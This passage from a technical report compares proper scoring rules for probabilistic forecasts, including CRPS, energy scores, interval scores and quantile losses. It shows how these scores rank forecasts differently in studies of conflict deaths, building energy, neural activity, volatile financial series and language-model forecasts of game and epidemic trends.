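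Each Murphy diagram covers a single quantile level, so evaluating a whole distribution requires the elementary scores at every level and threshold. Jordan writes the CRPS as twice the integral of these scores over all levels and thresholds, weighted equally. Unequal weights give a large family of other scores, including the threshold-weighted CRPS and averages of quantile losses. A forecaster with a lower expected elementary score than another at every level and threshold also has a lower expected score under the CRPS and every score in this family.

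No similarly simple plot covers every proper score. When an outcome has three or more categories, the elementary scores are so varied that every proper score has one arbitrarily close to it, so plotting them all would be no simpler than checking every score.

### One parameter that changes the winner

The CRPS also belongs to a family of scores with a single adjustable parameter, β. These energy scores replace the distances in the CRPS by their β-th power:

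E|X − y|^β − ½·E|X − X′|^β.

Energy scores are strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, and β = 1 gives the CRPS. At β = 2 the score is the squared error of the forecast's mean, which does not assess the rest of the distribution.

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, use this family to show how the winner can change. Their toy models predict a sine curve without noise, over inputs from −3 to 3. One model is too high by 0.1 everywhere. Another is exactly right except for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifteenth of the range, where it is too high by 2. Both issue single numbers, so the score is the average of the error raised to the power β:

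| β | Off by 0.1 everywhere | Off by 2 on a fifteenth of the range | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.631 | 0.077 | Rare large errors |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.094 | Rare large errors |
| 1 (CRPS) | 0.100 | 0.133 | Constant small error |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.267 | Constant small error |

The two models tie when 0.1^β = 2^β/15, which gives β = ln 15/ln 20, or about 0.90. A low β makes large errors count only slightly more than small ones, so the model that is usually exact scores better. The CRPS corresponds to β = 1, just above the tie, so a small reduction in β would reverse the ranking.

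Training a model on the score used to evaluate it does not guarantee the best result on that score. Landsgesell and colleagues retrained TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, with different values of β. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β they used for evaluation, while versions trained with larger values were not consistently the best at the β they were trained with.

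## Rankings compared on real forecasts

Two proper scores can rank flawed forecasts in opposite orders, but constructed examples do not show how often this happens in practice. Studies that score the same real forecasts in several ways are better evidence. Many papers can't be used for this comparison. For example, *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 95% intervals on the M4 series with that competition's own measures, and a CRPS can't be calculated from a single interval. The counts of swapped pairs below, and the rank correlations between the MSIS and other scores, were calculated for this report from published tables.

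### Deaths in armed conflict

The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, invited other teams in 2023 to forecast monthly deaths as full distributions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and the 24 entries from 13 teams. Using data up to April 2024, the teams forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also forecast the years 2018 to 2023 as a test. An entry could contain up to 1,000 simulated death counts per month for each country, or for each cell of a fine grid covering Africa and the Middle East.

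No deaths occur in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months, while a few have thousands. Hegre and colleagues chose three scores because users want different things from such forecasts:

- The CRPS is the main score. It covers the whole distribution and gives credit for probability placed near the outcome.
- A logarithmic score rewards probability placed on the outcome itself, which they call focus.
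- The 90% interval score mainly serves as a check on whether forecasts usually include the outcome.

The interval score is the one used in the M4 competition, but without the scaling denominator, which is unnecessary when every outcome is a number of deaths. The score uses 90% intervals because simulations showed that estimates of quantiles from 1,000 draws get worse further into the tails.

The logarithmic score needed more adaptation, because a forecaster whose draws all miss the outcome would get an infinite penalty. Hegre and colleagues sort the draws into 11 bins, from zero deaths to more than 1,000, and add one artificial draw to each bin. This limits the penalty to about 10. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a proper score, but the distortion is small. A forecaster who believes a bin has a 1% chance scores best on average by reporting 0.91%.

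The three scores differ most on early warnings. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. The table compares an honest forecast with one that rules out any deaths:

| Expected score | Honest forecast | No deaths for certain | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval score | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| CRPS | 1.188 | 1.200 | 1% |
| Binned logarithmic score | 0.094 | 0.114 | 18% |

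Both forecasts have a 90% interval from 0 to 0, so the warning does not improve the interval score. It improves the CRPS only slightly.

Hegre and colleagues planned to publish an evaluation of the entries in autumn 2025. Their design paper already scores four simple benchmarks on past years. These are the country-level results for 2022 and 2023:

| Benchmark | CRPS 2022 | Interval score 2022 | Log score 2022 | CRPS 2023 | Interval score 2023 | Log score 2023 |
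|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 121.0 | 2,419 | 1.63 | 53.5 | 1,071 | 1.61 |
| Last observed month continues | 131.0 | 2,599 | 1.12 | 679.0 | 13,523 | 1.12 |
| The country's own past 12 months | 124.0 | **2,142** | **0.69** | **50.4** | 1,043 | **0.68** |
| Random months from any country, past 20 years | **120.3** | 2,381 | 1.15 | 52.7 | **1,031** | 1.15 |

From 2018 to 2021, the CRPS and the interval score put the four benchmarks in the same order. In 2022 the CRPS favoured the benchmark that draws on all countries, and the interval score favoured the one based on the country's own recent history. In 2023 it was the other way round. Over the six years, the two scores ordered three of the 36 pairs differently, while the CRPS and the logarithmic score differed on eight.

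The forecast with the best CRPS in 2022 is the same for every country, so it can't show where violence is likely. Its CRPS was only 0.6% better than that of a forecast of zero deaths. A few large wars dominate the average CRPS, and none of the four benchmarks predicted them.

For the zero forecast, the interval score is exactly 20 times the CRPS, because both are proportional to the distance between a single number and the outcome. The same is true of any single-number forecast, so the two scores can rank forecasts differently only when at least one forecast has some spread. In 2022 the ratio was 17.3 for the forecast based on the country's own history, because its wider intervals reduced the penalties for misses.

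The results for 2023 also show how little the binned logarithmic score depends on how far a forecast misses. Once a forecast is in the wrong bin, the score penalizes an error of 50,000 deaths no more than an error of 500. Countries averaged 53.5 deaths a month, but the benchmark that repeats the last observed month had a CRPS of 679, so some of its forecasts must have been far too high. Its logarithmic score was still the same as in 2022.

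### Energy use in an office building

*Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (Park, Germain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on data from an office building in Japan. The models forecast occupancy, carbon dioxide, power for lighting and appliances, and energy for heating and cooling, up to six hours ahead in 15-minute steps. The tests covered eight zones in four seasons, giving 32 series for each signal.

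Every model received an MSIS and a wQL. These are the results for the two signals on which the scores disagree. "Untrained" means that the model had not been trained on the building's data:

| Model | Lighting MSIS | Lighting wQL | Heating and cooling MSIS | Heating and cooling wQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, small part retrained | 2.12 | 0.21 | 3.37 | 0.46 |
| Chronos, fully retrained | 2.32 | 0.23 | 3.35 | 0.47 |
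| TFT | 2.72 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 0.48 |
| DeepAR | 2.97 | 0.26 | 4.83 | 0.60 |
| Chronos, untrained | 4.70 | 0.48 | 4.51 | 0.66 |
| Moirai, untrained | 6.32 | 0.66 | 4.53 | 0.72 |
| TimesFM, untrained | 6.91 | 0.59 | 6.72 | 0.85 |
| N-BEATS | 7.29 | 0.75 | 5.54 | 0.83 |

The rank correlation between the MSIS and the wQL is 1.00 for occupancy, 0.99 for carbon dioxide, 0.98 for lighting and 0.90 for heating and cooling. Three pairs tie after rounding, and the two scores rank four of the other 109 pairs in opposite orders.

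One swap is between the two retrained versions of Chronos, which are almost level. In each of the other three, an untrained model does better on the MSIS despite worse point forecasts. For heating and cooling, Moirai's point error was 72% higher than DeepAR's, but its MSIS was 6% lower. One would expect this because the MSIS ignores the centre of the forecast, whereas the median makes up a third of the levels in this wQL.

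This close agreement arises partly because the wQL and the MSIS share two quantiles. The wQL here uses only levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the MSIS uses the interval from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile.

The MSIS also has an unusual penalty. An interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, so the correct penalty is 10 per unit of miss, but the formula printed by Park and colleagues uses 20, the penalty for a 90% interval. N-BEATS outputs a single number, so its MSIS should equal the penalty times its scaled point error. The ratio is about 20 on the three signals where rounding allows a check, which supports the printed value. With this penalty, a forecaster gets the best expected MSIS by reporting the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles instead of the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. For a normal distribution, this makes the interval 28% too wide but improves the expected MSIS by about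 7%. The same widening would worsen the wQL.

### Brain activity

*Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* compares 12 models and two baselines on recordings from the cortex of five mice. Its mean scaled interval score (MSIS) is an 80% interval score scaled by absolute outcomes, and its weighted quantile loss (wQL) covers the nine deciles.

The evaluators calculate the wQL by adding up the losses over all test windows and dividing once by the total of the absolute outcomes. For the MSIS, they divide by the absolute outcomes within each window and then average the results. A window with little brain activity can therefore count heavily in the MSIS but hardly affect the wQL, so the two scores could disagree even if they used the same quantiles.

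The paper shows the models' scores only in charts, so an exact rank correlation isn't available. It does state how long the forecasts stayed useful, meaning how far ahead they reached before a model's loss exceeded 95% of the loss from forecasting the past average. PatchTST, one of the best models, stayed useful for longer than a simple autoregressive model on every error measure. PatchTST lasted 1.80 seconds on the wQL and 1.65 to 1.97 seconds on the other three measures, which include the MSIS. The autoregressive model lasted 1.28 seconds on the wQL and 1.23 to 1.60 seconds on the others.

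### Series with changing volatility

Share prices and exchange rates go through calm and turbulent periods, so a good forecaster has to change the width of the intervals over time. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, compared four ways of turning a point forecasting model into a probabilistic one:

- Quantile regression trains the model on quantile loss at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.
- The bootstrap adds randomly chosen past errors to the point forecast.
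- Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) adjusts the quantiles to achieve the right coverage on held-back data.
- ProbRes, their own method, also draws on past errors but rescales them to match the volatility it predicts.

Each method was applied to three neural networks and five datasets, two of them simulated. ProbRes had the best CRPS, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, and the best MSIS in 13. Across all combinations, the two scores rank 14 of the 86 untied pairs of methods in opposite orders.

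The clearest disagreement is on daily returns of 15 industrial companies in the S&P 500. These are the results for a simple network called DLinear, with 95% margins of error from five repetitions:

| Method | CRPS | MSIS |
|---|---|---|
| ProbRes | 0.816 ± 0.003 | 5.22 ± 0.10 |
| Quantile regression | 0.817 ± 0.003 | 5.49 ± 0.07 |
| Bootstrap | 0.826 ± 0.000 | 5.61 ± 0.01 |
| CQR | 0.833 ± 0.003 | 5.33 ± 0.06 |

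CQR ranks last on the CRPS but second on the MSIS, and the margins separate it from quantile regression and the bootstrap on both scores. A plausible reason is that CQR's adjustment improves the outer quantiles, but holding back a fifth of the data leaves less for fitting the rest of the distribution.

Wang and colleagues calculate the CRPS from the nine deciles and the MSIS from 95% intervals, whose ends are at levels 0.025 and 0.975, so the two scores have no quantile level in common. Quantile regression was trained only between levels 0.1 and 0.9. The ends of its 95% intervals therefore depend on extrapolation, and its MSIS partly measures how well that extrapolation works.

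The MSIS figures for exchange rates also call for caution. Wang and colleagues use a seasonal lag of 30 for every dataset, including daily exchange rates forecast 30 days ahead. If exchange rates were a random walk with constant volatility, a perfect forecaster would have an MSIS of about 4 with this scaling. The best method scored 21 and the worst 102. A few series with small denominators or very poor intervals may dominate these averages.

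### Language models and forecasts of growth

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), the choice of score determines whether more capable language models seem to forecast better or worse. The researchers had computer players play Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival civilizations, and stopped each game partway through. A language model then read a report of about 350 lines on the state of the game and forecast what would happen next.

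Some questions asked for the probability of an event, such as a civilization having more money at a later turn than at an earlier one. Merrill and colleagues scored these with the Brier score. Matching questions asked for quantiles of the value itself, at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The researchers joined the five quantiles with straight lines to approximate a distribution function and calculated the CRPS from it.

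They then compared 28 models' average scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks. A positive correlation below means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

| Questions | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| All six quantities, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| All six quantities, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier score | +0.45 |
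| Four quantities that often fell, shortest horizon | Quantile loss at 0.9 | +0.78 |
| Four quantities that often fell, longest horizon | Quantile loss at 0.9 | −0.57 |

For the four quantities that often fell (money, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation at the 0.1 quantile stayed roughly flat across horizons. For the other two, number of technologies and overall game score, more capable models had slightly better CRPS values even at the longest horizon. The correlation of −0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.72 to −0.02, so on its own it is only just significant.

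The reversal might have occurred because the yes-or-no questions differed from those forecast with quantiles. Merrill and colleagues therefore used the same five-quantile forecasts to calculate the probability that each value would exceed the median outcome. For the four quantities that often fell, the correlation was +0.50 for the resulting Brier scores and −0.51 for the CRPS. The forecasts and outcomes were identical, so the change of sign must be due to the score.

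#### Why the correlation reverses

More capable models are better at detecting accelerating growth, and they raise their upper quantiles to match. This improves the forecast if the growth continues. If it stops, the 0.9 quantile can be so far above the outcome that the loss is large, even though the penalty is only 0.1 per unit of distance.

Simulated epidemics support this explanation. The models received data on 60 days of rising infections and forecast up to 210 days ahead, a period in which a public health measure reversed the growth. The correlation between capability and CRPS was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. Merrill and colleagues also found negative correlations for COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, which they had chosen because the trend was known to have broken. Their 1,339 measles series from before the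 vaccine were not selected this way, and the correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.42 at 16 weeks.

A Brier score at one threshold barely reflects such an error. Suppose a forecast has a 0.75 quantile of 1,000 cases and a 0.9 quantile of 1,000,000, and the outcome is 500. The Brier score is at most 0.0625 at any threshold between those quantiles, but the CRPS adds up these penalties across the whole 999,000-case range, which comes to about 32,500.

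This also explains why more capable models had a worse CRPS for measles but better Brier scores. Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile of the outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The CRPS penalty must come mostly from thresholds above this range, which few outcomes reached. Merrill and colleagues suggest Brier scores at several upper-tail thresholds as an alternative to the CRPS, but those thresholds would have to include values far above those normally seen.

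Coverage is misleading here too. On average, 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 0.9 quantiles at the longest horizon in the game. More capable models came closer to the target of 90%, but their quantile loss was worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a cautious forecaster gives a 0.9 quantile of 100 for ten series, six of which end at 50 and four at 200. Coverage is 60% and the average loss is 39. A bolder forecaster raises the quantile to 210 for one of the series that ended at 200, and to 2,000 for one that ended at 50. Coverage rises to 70%, but the average loss rises to 49.

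A few very large overestimates probably explain the poor average scores on measles. Three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each averaged more than 100,000. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse scores to the common situation in which outcomes stay low. That explanation is doubtful for measles because, by their own figures, only 21% of outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the models' 0.9 quantiles on average, so most forecasts were too low.

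#### What the study implies for the MSIS

The study compares the CRPS with the Brier score and does not calculate an interval score. However, the 80% interval score is ten times the sum of the quantile losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9. Since one of these losses was flat across model capability and the other favoured less capable models, the 80% interval score would probably also favour less capable models at long horizons.

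The answer is less clear for the 95% interval used in M4, because the models did not report quantiles at 0.025 and 0.975, and the five-quantile CRPS contains little information about the outer fifth of the distribution. A unit of underestimation counts nine times as much as a unit of overestimation at level 0.9, and 39 times as much at level 0.975. Many outcomes exceeded the models' upper quantiles, so a 95% interval score would give more credit for raising those quantiles. But the more capable models might have raised their 0.975 quantiles even further than their 0.9 quantiles, and the study has no data on this.

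### Separating the causes of disagreement

The choice of levels can account for some disagreement between an interval score and a score of the whole distribution. For normal outcomes, a small fractional error r in the spread costs as much as a shift of the centre by 0.71r standard deviations under the CRPS, and by 1.96r under the 95% interval score. Two scores disagree about a forecaster with the wrong spread and one with the wrong centre if the shift lies between these tie values. The table gives the tie values for each study's scores, assuming the correct penalty for the 80% interval:

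| Study | Distribution score | Tie value | Interval | Tie value | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy | Levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.88 | 80% | 1.28 | 4 of 109 (4%) |
| Conflict deaths | CRPS | 0.71 | 90% | 1.64 | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Changing volatility | Nine deciles | 0.66 | 95% | 1.96 | 14 of 86 (16%) |

Disagreement is more common where the tie values are further apart. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since conflict deaths are far from normally distributed, but the order matches what the theory predicts. The close agreement in the building study is therefore weak evidence of how an M4-style MSIS and a full CRPS would compare.

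Noise explains much of the disagreement in the volatility study. Only two of its 14 swaps have margins of error that separate the methods on both scores, and both involve CQR in the S&P 500 table. On one of the simulated datasets, the margins are 23% to 50% of the MSIS but only 1% to 3% of the CRPS, so noise in the MSIS could easily account for all five swaps there. In the conflict data, a few wars determine each year's averages, so the 36 pairs over six years provide much less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would.

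Scaling can't explain the ranking swaps in the conflict data, because neither score is scaled there. It might contribute to the swaps in the building study, where the MSIS divides by the typical day-to-day change and the wQL by the average size of the signal, so the two scores can give the same zone different weights. An evaluator could test this by dividing both scores by the same number for each series and ranking the models again.

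The choice between the median and the mean can matter even more. To separate the effects of model size and instruction training, Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1, each in a basic and an instruction-trained version, using ten simulated continuations of each epidemic series. For the smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, instruction training raised the median CRPS by only 19% at the longest horizon. For the same forecasts, it multiplied the mean CRPS by 360, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest tenths of the results.
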